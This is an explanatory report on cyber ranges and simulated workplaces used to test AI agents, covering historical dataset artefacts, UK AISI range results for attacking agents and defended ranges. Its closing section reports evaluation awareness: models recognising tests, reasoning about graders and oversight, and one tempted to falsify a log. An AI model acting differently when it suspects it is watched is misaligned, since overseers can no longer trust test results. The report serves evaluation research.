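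Mixing in real traffic is an easy fix. If one source of traffic has 29 addresses and the other has 24,924, the mixture must have between 24,924 and 24,953, so it looks much like the real traffic. The fix fails for kinds of traffic that the real source lacks. The university server received no connections over telnet, an old way of logging in remotely, so mixing would have left the artefacts in the simulated telnet sessions. The university also couldn't publish its traffic, which brings back the privacy problem that the simulation was supposed to solve.

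Researchers kept using the recordings anyway, because there was little else to use. The 1998 traffic became the basis of a machine-learning competition with 25 participants. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues wrote in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (2009) that people still used the 1999 data widely despite its known artefacts, and they reported another artefact, extreme variation over time. A range has the advantage that its operators can correct a fault before the next event, whereas a fault in the recordings remained in every downloaded copy.

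### Attackers who are too weak or too hurried

Realism also depends on the people who play the attackers, and the Pentagon's test office has complained about them for years. Most of its findings come from exercises and tests on live military networks, not from ranges, but ranges draw their red teams from the same limited supply.

The shortage of red teams that DOT&E reported in fiscal 2016 had already delayed tests and left the remaining members too busy to train enough to keep up with the tools of advanced adversaries. A year later, the office reported that scheduling conflicts were increasing. Members of other military teams could help play an attacker, but they lacked the skills and certification to work as red teams on military networks. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s cybersecurity tests aren’t realistic, tough enough*, DOT&E still described the red teams as stretched thin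 for fiscal 2021 and asked for automation to ease their work. DOT&E again asked for fully staffed teams in its fiscal 2025 assessment, so the shortage probably continues.

A test with weak attackers is still informative if they get in, because a network that can't stop them won't stop stronger ones. In 2016, red teams imitating moderate or even less capable intruders routinely broke into military networks and stayed there unnoticed. If the defence holds, however, nobody knows whether a better attacker would have got through. DOT&E found in 2017 that military defences were improving, which makes capable attackers more necessary in tests.

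Red teams, which play the attackers, have too little time. Most tests and exercises in 2017 lasted a week or two, while a foreign intelligence service can spend months preparing. The fiscal 2021 findings listed too little time on the network among the most frequent gaps, along with limited tools, unrealistic rules about what red teams may do, and poor campaign planning. The year before, C4ISRNET reported that DOT&E wanted red teams to better portray near-peer adversaries, countries with abilities close to America's. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 requests for better stand-ins for enemies and their networks suggest that the gap remains, but they don't show how large it is.

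Cyber ranges could allow attacks that are too risky for live networks. Commanders seldom permit a fully realistic attack on a live network during an exercise, and in 2016 DOT&E thought ranges might be the only acceptable place for one. But ranges are of limited use if nobody available can carry out the most dangerous attacks.

The office was also unhappy with tests of offensive tools, programs the military uses to break into or disrupt an enemy's computers. In fiscal 2016 it sponsored several tests in which people used a tool from start to finish against a thinking opponent. The results "differed greatly" from those of earlier, limited laboratory tests and revealed problems that those tests had missed. In 2017 it found that most tests by the military services had no one defending or maintaining the target. A commander would learn little from a laboratory test in which a tool shut down a server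 for three days if a real administrator would notice and restart it within an hour.

For fiscal 2020, DOT&E still found that such testing was neither routine nor rigorous enough to give commanders confidence. Testers needed better access to intelligence about the targets, since they can't build a faithful copy of a network they know little about. General Paul Nakasone, then head of U.S. Cyber Command, said in 2019 that these tools rarely keep working for six months. A range that takes months to prepare a realistic target may therefore finish after the tool has stopped working.

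Testing attacks by radio was another gap. In 2017 the office wanted more tools and expertise for tests that use radio, radar or sound, and in 2020 it asked for ranges that could assess tools delivered over the air. Since then the Navy has opened its range at Patuxent River, which offers radio equipment, so the gap has probably narrowed. A metal cage like the one in Orlando keeps signals in, but tests inside it don't show whether a signal would work across several kilometres of a crowded city.

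### Why more fidelity is not always better

There are three objections to making a range copy everything as closely as possible, even though the Lincoln recordings may seem to support doing so. The most obvious is cost.

Staff have to reset every detail added to a range. A virtual desktop can return to a saved state quickly, but someone may need to reload a physical factory controller's software by hand, and a mailbox with five years of history takes longer to restore and check than an empty one. If a test has to run hundreds of times, the tester may learn more from a slightly cruder network that resets in a minute than from an excellent one that takes a day.

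Realism also makes it harder to find out why something happened. Suppose the copied office has ten realistic features that might affect an attack, such as an unpatched desktop, a forgotten account and a careless clerk. Testing every combination of these features would take 2^10, or 1,024, set-ups. A tester who leaves all ten in place can see that the attack succeeded but not which features allowed it.

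Random variation increases the number of runs a test needs. If the range replays the same day each time, one run per firewall shows which firewalls stop a given attack. If the simulated staff vary their behaviour, the test can only estimate each firewall's success rate. If one firewall stops the attack 60% of the time and another 70%, then with 20 runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points, so the test could easily pick the worse firewall. It takes about 180 runs each before the ten-point difference is twice its standard error. Varied staff are still worth simulating to find out how a firewall will do in a real office, but they add many runs for little benefit when testing whether it recognises a particular worm.

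How realistic a range needs to be depends on the question it is used to answer. Mahoney and Chan thought that the artefacts in the Lincoln data might matter little for systems that look for known patterns of particular attacks, which don't need to know what normal traffic looks like. But the same data were badly misleading for systems that learn normal traffic and flag deviations from it.

Nobody knows beforehand which details matter. Lincoln Laboratory tried to match the ones that seemed important, including the mix of services, the hours of work and even the pairs of words in email. Hardly anyone would have thought to match the number of routers between the attacker and the recording point, which also turned out to matter. A team deciding what to leave out has to rely on the understanding of attacks and defences that the test is supposed to improve.

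Testers can reduce this risk without copying everything. They can run a deliberately crude detector, as Mahoney and Chan did, before trusting the scores of more sophisticated ones. If the crude detector does well, something in the environment is revealing which activity is an attack. Testers can also launch harmless activity from the attackers' machines and ordinary activity from elsewhere, and see whether a program can tell the machines apart. Or they can change a detail that should be irrelevant and rerun the test. These checks take little work, but they only find artefacts in the features that someone thought to examine.

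### Has anyone checked a range against the real thing?

The most direct way to check a range's realism would be to run the same attacks on the range and on the live network it copies, then compare the results. No published study seems to have done this. Military testers may have made such comparisons in secret, but there is no public evidence of how closely the success of a red team, product or AI agent on a range predicts its success on the real system.

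Some work comes close to comparing test results with results in real use. Mahoney and Chan compared simulated traffic with real traffic, but the real traffic came from their own server rather than the Air Force base that the simulation imitated, and they never ran their attacks on a live network. DOT&E's 2016 tests of offensive tools compared limited laboratory tests with more realistic ones, which is evidence that fidelity can change a result, but its account doesn't compare either with the tools' use against a real enemy. Some of the intrusion-detection systems also went through a real-time evaluation at the Air Force Research Laboratory in 1999, but this took place on another test network, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*.

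Studies that compare attacks on a range with the same attacks on a live network are rare for good reasons. People build ranges for attacks that are too dangerous to try on the live network, so the most important cases have no live results to compare against. Live networks also change from week to week, and an owner who allowed the attack would probably not want to publish the results. A single comparison would also show little about ranges in general, because a range may copy an office well but not a power station.

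A partial check would still be feasible. Testers could run the same detector on the live network and on its copy for a month, without any attack, and count the false alarms on each. If the live network produced 300 a day and the copy produced ten, the copy's background traffic would be too clean, and tests on the range would greatly overstate the detector's accuracy. A red team could also try the harmless early steps of an attack on both networks, such as mapping the network and looking for forgotten accounts, and record which steps worked and when the defenders noticed. This would leave the destructive steps unvalidated, but many intrusions depend on the early ones, and a range that reproduces those poorly probably reproduces the later steps poorly too.

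## What have AI agents shown when tested on ranges?

In April 2026 an AI agent completed a whole attack on one of the British government's ranges for the first time. By December, two newer models had completed the attack on a much harder range in every uninterrupted attempt. These results have not been compared with results on a live network, so they are better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of what they would achieve against a particular company.

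### An earlier case: security products that use AI

Testers were evaluating AI on ranges before it could carry out an attack. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, built a range for testing security products, especially those that use machine learning. It designed the range around two national challenges for the government, which compared the products' effectiveness and operating costs. One challenge used 100,000 samples of malicious software to test programs that protect individual computers. The other tested whether products could spot intrusions, some much more covert than others, in the heavy traffic of a business network.

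The laboratory automated the tests because every product had to be tested in the same experiment, and staff couldn't repeat tests of this size by hand. Automation also let the laboratory test a later product and compare it with the earlier ones.

The designers found it particularly hard to avoid leaving easy signs of malicious activity for the products to learn, the same problem that spoiled the Lincoln Laboratory recordings.

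Those products only had to recognise attacks, whereas the agents in more recent tests have to carry them out.

### The Last Ones

"The Last Ones", the corporate range of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has about 20 machines on four subnets, which are separate sections of a network. Specialists put vulnerabilities in these machines and arranged them into a 32-step attack, from a first look around to control of the whole network. The agent starts with access to the network, as if someone had already got past the outer defences. AISI estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

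AISI counts the steps an agent completes in each attempt and averages them, usually over ten attempts. It plots the average against the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) used, up to 100 million per attempt. The plot shows how far each model gets with a given amount of computing. AISI also marks milestones in the attack and reports how many attempts reached the end.

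But the steps aren't equally hard. An agent may pass ten easy ones and then spend the rest of its budget on the eleventh. The score doesn't show why it stopped there. AISI points out that the agent may lack the skill for that step or may be bad at sustaining a long task.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

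Mythos Preview's three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of Mythos Preview's lead in the average therefore came from the three attempts it completed.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that GPT-5.5's performance showed the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. A testbed also has to record the exact version it tested because, as the two Mythos Preview results show, versions with the same product name can get quite different scores.

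AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack. Mythos Preview failed there in April, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower was completed later than the 32-step range, so having few steps does not make a range easy.

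By July, two later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed the full simulation of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The best of them, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

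### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but a model that really succeeds 20% or 50% of the time could easily get the same result. A 95% confidence interval gives the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small numbers. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96, the ends of the interval are

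(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With three successes in ten, this gives 36% plus or minus 25 percentage points, or about 11% to 60%. The table applies the same formula to the other results. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | Range | Complete attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
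| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a lot, but that doesn't prove the versions are equally good, so it is better to test the difference directly. The two versions had nine successes between them. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's doubled score on The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence that it is better. It probably is better, and part of the evidence is that it also finished Cooling Tower.

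The same calculation for Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview gives 21%. The average number of steps helps here because it also uses information from the failed attempts. A single success shows that a model can finish the range, but ranking two models reliably takes many more attempts.

Suppose one model's true success rate is 30% and another's is 60%. A tester needs about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Smaller differences require far more attempts.

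### How many copies a range needs

Computing for those 84 attempts would be fairly cheap, at about $7,100 in total, based on AISI's figure of about $85 for a 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same attempt costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

Time is a bigger problem, because if each attempt takes 15 hours, one copy of the range would be busy for more than seven weeks. With 42 copies, the tester could finish in 30 hours but would need to run about 840 machines at once. Each copy would also have to start clean and be kept separate from the others.

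After its 2016 upgrade, the National Cyber Range had more than enough virtual machines to test AI agents, but it could run only eight events at once. The military built it for a few large, varied events, whereas tests of AI agents need many small, identical ones. There is already a commercial market for ranges that can do this. SpecterOps, the security company that helped build AISI's ranges, offers customers many copies of a range at once in its *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

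### What an undefended network leaves out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents lost no points for setting off alarms. Suppose two agents reach the payroll database in the copied office, one after a thousand failed logins and the other after none. They get the same score, although a competent administrator would probably have stopped the first. The scores therefore don't measure whether an agent could stay hidden or finish before someone cut it off.

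These tests also can't show whether an agent could get into a network from outside, because the agent starts with access. And since the designers planted the vulnerabilities, a route to the end always exists. A real network may have no such route, or one that its owners don't know about.

AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The tests couldn't establish how it would do against a well-defended network. The scores may be too low, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

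### AI agents as defenders

One way to make a range harder is to have another AI agent defend it, as Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues did in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026). They have a commercial interest in the results, since most of them work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied some of the test networks. In *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, Alias Robotics uses tests on these networks to promote its models.

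The researchers used three tiers of environment. The simplest were two practice networks from the company Hack The Box, where attackers look for "flags", pieces of hidden text that prove they reached a certain place. These networks don't allow custom defenders, so the researchers used them only to test attackers. Opus 4.5 found all five flags on a two-machine network in 77 minutes. On a 15-machine network, Opus 4.6 found 14 of 27. Another attempt there found 19, but the researchers disallowed five of those because the agent had looked up published solutions.

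Eight of Opus 4.5's ten attempts on the larger network ended early because connections dropped or tools froze. If the researchers had counted these as ordinary failures, the results would have reflected the network's reliability as much as the model's ability. A testbed needs a rule for such cases before testing starts, or testers could discard the failures they dislike.

The middle tier was MHBench, free software that builds networks of 2 to 30 machines. With no defender and an hour for each network, Opus 4.6 found 67 of 164 flags across eight networks. The most complex tier was two private exercises from CYBER RANGES. One imitates a technology company, and the other imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency in a military intelligence scenario. In both exercises, the researchers counted the machines that the attacker gained full control of.

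Opus 4.6 was the attacker in all the defended tests. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that can run on an organisation's own computers.

| Network | Attacker alone | Against AI defenders |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 with one machine defended, 0 of 6 with all defended |
| MHBench, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 with one machine defended, 0 of 30 with all defended |
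| Technology company | 6 and 11 of 13 machines in two sessions | 6 of 13 against Opus 4.6, 11 of 13 against alias2-mini |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | 3 to 16 machines in four sessions | None against either defender |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say in their summary that defenders cut the attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, but some of their results were worse for the defenders. Attackers still found 67% of the flags on the small MHBench network and up to 70% on the large one when the defender protected a single machine. Against alias2-mini, the attacker took 85% of the technology company's machines, the same share as in the better of the two undefended sessions.

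In the complete defences on MHBench's 30-machine network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that the attacker could reach none of the servers. In a real firm, this could also stop customers from reaching the website. The researchers counted captured flags but did not measure whether the servers could still do their work. A defended range should score both, because otherwise a defender could get the top score by switching everything off.

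On the 30-machine network, a single copy of Opus 4.6 with access to every machine stopped the attacker completely for $1.31 in model fees. Running a separate copy on each machine achieved the same result for $63.

The evidence from the two larger exercises is weaker, because the researchers ran only one session for each combination of network and defender. At the technology company, they credit the Opus 4.6 defender with cutting the number of lost machines from 11 to 6. But 11 was the better of the attackers' two results without a defender. The other was 6, the same as with the defender, although crashing workstations held that attacker back. The defender did seem to slow the attack, which took about 12 hours instead of four. The defender still lost, because it changed the staff's passwords but left the monitoring system poorly protected, and the attacker got back in through that system.

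In the other exercise, the attacker took 16 machines in about 48 hours across several undefended sessions. The defended sessions lasted seven hours or less, so a fairer comparison is the shortest undefended session, in which the attacker took three machines in about four hours. Even this comparison may overstate the defenders' effect. The alias2-mini defender put some of its protections on the wrong machine and watched the wrong part of the network, yet the attacker still got nothing. The researchers attribute this mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in place, which may also explain some of the Opus 4.6 defender's success.

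In ten runs on an enterprise network from CYBER RANGES, AI agents imitating known hacking groups attacked while AI defenders tried to stop them. The attackers broke into between 2 and 12 machines in every run.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that a defended range will stay difficult because better models will improve the defence as well as the attack. This may be right, but an attacker's score would then also depend on how much the defender has improved. If next year's attacker and defender are both twice as good, the attacker's success rate may stay at 30% even though the attacker has become far more dangerous to an ordinary company. Testers can measure the attacker's progress by keeping an old defender as a fixed opponent. Attackers will eventually beat that defender every time, so a range would need both fixed and updated defenders.

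There is little independent evidence about AI defenders. An earlier study of contests between AI attackers and defenders found no significant difference in their performance, but it shares an author with *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Nobody can repeat the study on the original platform, because Hack The Box has since closed it. Outsiders now have more networks to work with, because another open project offers eight that resemble company networks, with 156 internal machines in total, and tools to run agents and verify their results.

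Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also cite a trial outside any range. ARTEMIS, a system of several AI agents, tested the security of a university network with 8,000 machines and did better than nine of the ten human participants. The trial was much closer to real conditions than a range is, but it can't be used to validate a range without a matching copy of the network.

### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that protects individual machines. The agent has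 to gain administrative control of the research section.

The designers did not deliberately leave a route to that goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, second-hand, that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route. This makes the range more like a real network, whose owners hope no route exists. But it also makes partial progress harder to credit, because without a known route there is no list of steps to count.

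Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, excluding one that an infrastructure fault cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

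Perfect scores still leave some uncertainty. The 95% interval is 76% to 100% for 12 out of 12 and 74% to 100% for 11 out of 11.

AISI needed several copies of Zero Energy, because its twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra could not have fit into the test period one after another. The tests took place between 10 and 13 November, a period of at most 96 hours. The fastest run took a little over five hours and half of the runs took at least 15.4, so the twelve runs needed at least 124 hours in total.

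A mistake in a router's settings gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended, letting them reach protected internal systems directly, though without login details. The results therefore show what the models could do from inside the network, but not whether they could have broken in. The mistake probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. It does show that such a mistake can get past expert review, even on a range that took months to build.

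Other features made the range easier to attack than a well-run company's network. According to Help Net Security, there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects login details, because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. OpenAI's safeguards against cyber attacks were also off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with these models.

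The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of a real office's clutter. These omissions could have made it easier or harder to attack, since clutter helps intruders but cloud services may add protection. The NCSC thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many live company networks. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said it was possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies by themselves. He also said the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

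AISI ran these tests without an internet connection. It had deliberately allowed internet access in some other range tests, and OpenAI reported an incident in which its models used that access.

### How quickly ranges saturate

A range is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. The Last Ones was close to saturation by July 2026, about three months after the first model finished it. The two Astra models saturated Zero Energy immediately. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as saying that a model solved the range the first time anyone used it.

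Zero Energy separated the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but each of the three scored either 0% or 100%. Testers learn most from scores in between, which can show both improvements and setbacks. The jump from 0% to 100% suggests that the range covers a narrow band of difficulty and that the leading models passed through it in a single generation.

Making the attack longer may keep a range difficult for only a few more months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, doubling the time a range takes a human expert would gain its builders less than five months, about as long as AISI took to build Zero Energy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. The estimate comes from shorter tasks rather than ranges, so it gives only a rough idea of how long a new range would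 stay difficult, but it suggests that a testbed's builders need to start on the next range before the current one opens.

They can also vary the difficulty of an existing range. For the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and offer two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Testers can lower the token limit too. AISI already limits its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens each, because without a limit the newest models succeed too often for it to measure their progress. But a low limit understates what an attacker with more money could do, so testers should report results at a high limit as well.

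Evaluators can still use a saturated range to compare models by time and cost. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed attempt on Zero Energy, but the newer one typically took about a third as long and cost well under half as much. Older ranges are also useful for tracking open-weight models, which AISI found in July were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. GLM-5.2, for example, stalled after step 11 of The Last Ones, leaving 21 steps on which its successors can improve.

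## What must a testbed simulate beyond a network, and will agents recognise the test?

A testbed for agents that attack networks needs to simulate little besides the network. If the agents pay bills or answer customers, it also needs colleagues who answer questions, customers who complain, websites that change, money that can run out, permissions, and months of old email and files. These agents' mistakes may also go unnoticed for weeks. Cyber ranges supply permissions and some files, and many have simulated staff who browse the web and send email, but those staff are there to produce traffic and seldom have to answer questions.

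### A month of invoices

Suppose the firm in the copied office asks an agent to pay its suppliers for all of March. The agent can read the accounts mailbox and the purchase records, and it can send payments of up to $1,000 through the bank's website. A manager has to approve larger payments.

Suppose a supplier asks for $4,800 for some laptops, but the purchase order is for $4,300. The agent being tested emails the employee who ordered them. The testbed then needs a simulated employee who knows that the extra $500 is for fast delivery, replies the next morning, and doesn't know things that only the test's designers know.

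On 9 March a fraudulent email announces that the cleaning company has changed its bank account. The best clue to the fraud is a message from last June, in which the company's owner promised to announce any such change by telephone. So the mailbox has to go back at least to June. It also needs thousands of irrelevant messages, because an agent could read everything in a nearly empty mailbox.

On 16 March the bank redesigns its payment page. On 28 March the firm has to pay its staff, and it won't have enough money if the agent has paid every supplier early.

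Delayed consequences are probably the hardest part to build. If the agent pays the electricity bill into the wrong account on 5 March, the electricity company should send a reminder about two weeks later and a sterner one in April. The designers can't write a fixed set of messages in advance, because the right messages depend on what the agent does. They need rules or simulated people that react to its actions and stay consistent with one another, so that the bank statement, the firm's accounts and the reminders all reflect the same mistake.

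The testbed also needs the control over time that DARPA wanted for its range, so that it can skip the quiet hours and simulate a month of activity in less than a month.

A testbed should also report serious mistakes separately from the share of work done correctly. An agent that handles 199 of 200 invoices correctly but sends one large payment to a fraudster scores 99.5%, even though the firm may have lost more than the agent saved.

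### What current environments supply

Earlier environments had working websites and applications, but did not simulate a company that persisted from one task to the next. WebArena's tasks were mostly short and narrow, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026). TheAgentCompany simulated a software company with internal websites, a chat system and co-workers. But *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) points out that each of its tasks creates or resets its own environment, so a wrong payment in one task can't cause a reminder in another.

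Three environments from 2026 come closer to the month of invoices. OSWorld 2.0 gives agents long tasks on a real desktop. WorkWorlds includes PharmaCo, a pharmaceutical company that Hua and Lian reconstructed from records that a real company donated. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) presents Microsoft's AutoBuddy-Bench, a simulated company with a six-month history.

| Environment | Contents | Scoring | Results |
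|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | 108 tasks and 31 self-hosted websites. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours | Final state of the computer, checked at about 27 points per task | The best agent finished 20.6% of tasks and earned 54.8% of partial credit |
| WorkWorlds, September 2026 | Eight tasks in six jobs, each with access to hundreds of files | 72 criteria for the finished work | Three agents met 59.7% to 79.5% of the criteria when given all the files |
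| AutoBuddy-Bench, November 2026 | 120 tasks belonging to 44 employees | Whether the agent found each task, and what it then changed | 17 models scored from 0.23 to 0.70 out of 1 |

One OSWorld 2.0 task is a small version of the invoice job. To submit an expense claim, the agent has to read the company's rules, find amounts in receipts, match them to charges on a bank's website and copy the employee's details from an earlier claim. A new email can arrive while the agent is working and change what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask a simulated user, who answers only from facts the designers supplied.

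The situation changes during only ten of the 108 tasks, and only six require the agent to ask the user a question. The builders also host the websites themselves, which keeps results reproducible but means that the sites never change unexpectedly, as a real bank's website might.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did much of the work on many tasks without finishing them. Agents typically lost track of a requirement, missed a message that arrived late, or guessed instead of asking. None of the models compared by task length finished a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these scores are probably out of date. Running the whole benchmark once with Opus 4.8 cost roughly $7,800, or about $72 per task.

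In AutoBuddy-Bench, the agent has to find its own tasks. It reads one employee's mail, chats, calendar and files as they stood on a particular day, lists the tasks the employee owes, and carries them out. The simulator generates the company's history beforehand and calculates each correct outcome from its records and rules. The grader compares the workspace before and after to identify what the agent changed. The weakest models overlooked many tasks, while the strongest found most of them but made mistakes carrying them out, most often in business systems such as those for sales and finance.

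This covers a good deal of the invoice job, but each test lasts one simulated day, so the agent never has to deal with the results of what it did the week before. It also has advance permission for every change, so the test can't show whether it would wait for a manager's approval. Even within a day, one task sometimes changed records that another depended on, so the answer calculated for the second task was no longer correct. Chen and colleagues excluded such tasks if the agent failed them, up to seven in a run. Over a month of invoices, almost every payment affects the money left for the next one, so the grader would have to keep recalculating the right answer.

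Hua and Lian measured how much difference the old files make. Two experts each picked the files needed for PharmaCo's eight tasks, usually about nine per task. Agents met 76.7% of the criteria when they had only those files and 68.0% when they had everything the employee could see. The extra difficulty was in finding the right evidence, since agents did about equally well in both conditions once they had found it. With only eight tasks, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.0 to 15.6 percentage points. Still, agents' scores would probably be too high in a testbed that contained only the relevant files. The scores would also depend on who chose the files, since swapping one expert's selection for the other's changed the score on a task by 6.6 points on average.

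A testbed can use an invented company history instead of a real firm's. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026) describes 1,000 artificial computers, each with its own files and work history, and each used for one long simulation. Inventing the files is easier than finding 1,000 donors and doesn't expose anyone's email, but invented files may lack the odd details that make real ones difficult.

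*MiniCorp* (2026) includes delayed consequences by connecting an e-commerce company run by agents to a simulated market, where the agents see how the market responds to their decisions. Agents given explicit long-term guidance kept experimenting with advertising despite weak early returns. An agent's success there depends on the designers' assumptions about how shoppers behave, which may be harder to check than a bank balance.

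Simulated people also need checking. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes comparing each simulated user with the real person it imitates, to check that it keeps the same goal and requirements and that it writes and judges work in the same way. For example, the simulated employee who ordered the laptops should still want them by Friday, and should write one-line emails if the real employee does. An AI model does much of this checking, so it may miss faults that a person would notice.

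Most parts of the invoice month exist in some environment, but no single environment seems to combine a long history, limited permissions, people who answer, and consequences that build up over weeks.

### How testers measure evaluation awareness

Every invented file or simulated reply also gives an agent a chance to notice that the company is fake. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is in a test. Researchers measure it by asking the model, reading its reasoning, and examining or altering its internal representations.

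To check whether a model can recognise a test, testers can show it one record from a test and one from real use, then ask which is the test. Guessing would be right half the time. They can also show it a single record and ask whether it came from a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, when classifying records of its own work, labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The model seems to have relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

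This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but the model may not think about the question otherwise. So testers also search the reasoning that many models write before answering, where a model may remark that a situation looks like a test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat such remarks as a lower bound on awareness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They think the rate at which models recognise a test when asked is closer to an upper bound.

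Training can make these remarks much more common. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They tested experimental versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a stage of training that rewarded it for solving hard problems. During that stage, the share of samples with a remark that the model was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In a later post, OpenAI stressed that this stage included no alignment scenarios, and that the rate of such remarks stayed at zero on tests of ability. Reasoning about graders and oversight did become more common on both kinds of test. OpenAI thinks such reasoning is broadly useful for earning rewards, which would explain why it appeared without anyone training for it.

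Newer models don't always mention a possible test more often than older ones. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the testers couldn't see its reasoning.

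Automated searches make mistakes, too. When people checked the remarks flagged by an automated search in *Propensity Inference* (2026), all those from models other than Claude were false alarms or ambiguous. A fall in the rate of such remarks can also be misleading. In one of OpenAI's tests, which tempted o3 to falsify a log, later training cut reasoning about oversight and grading from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or just to stop writing down its suspicions.

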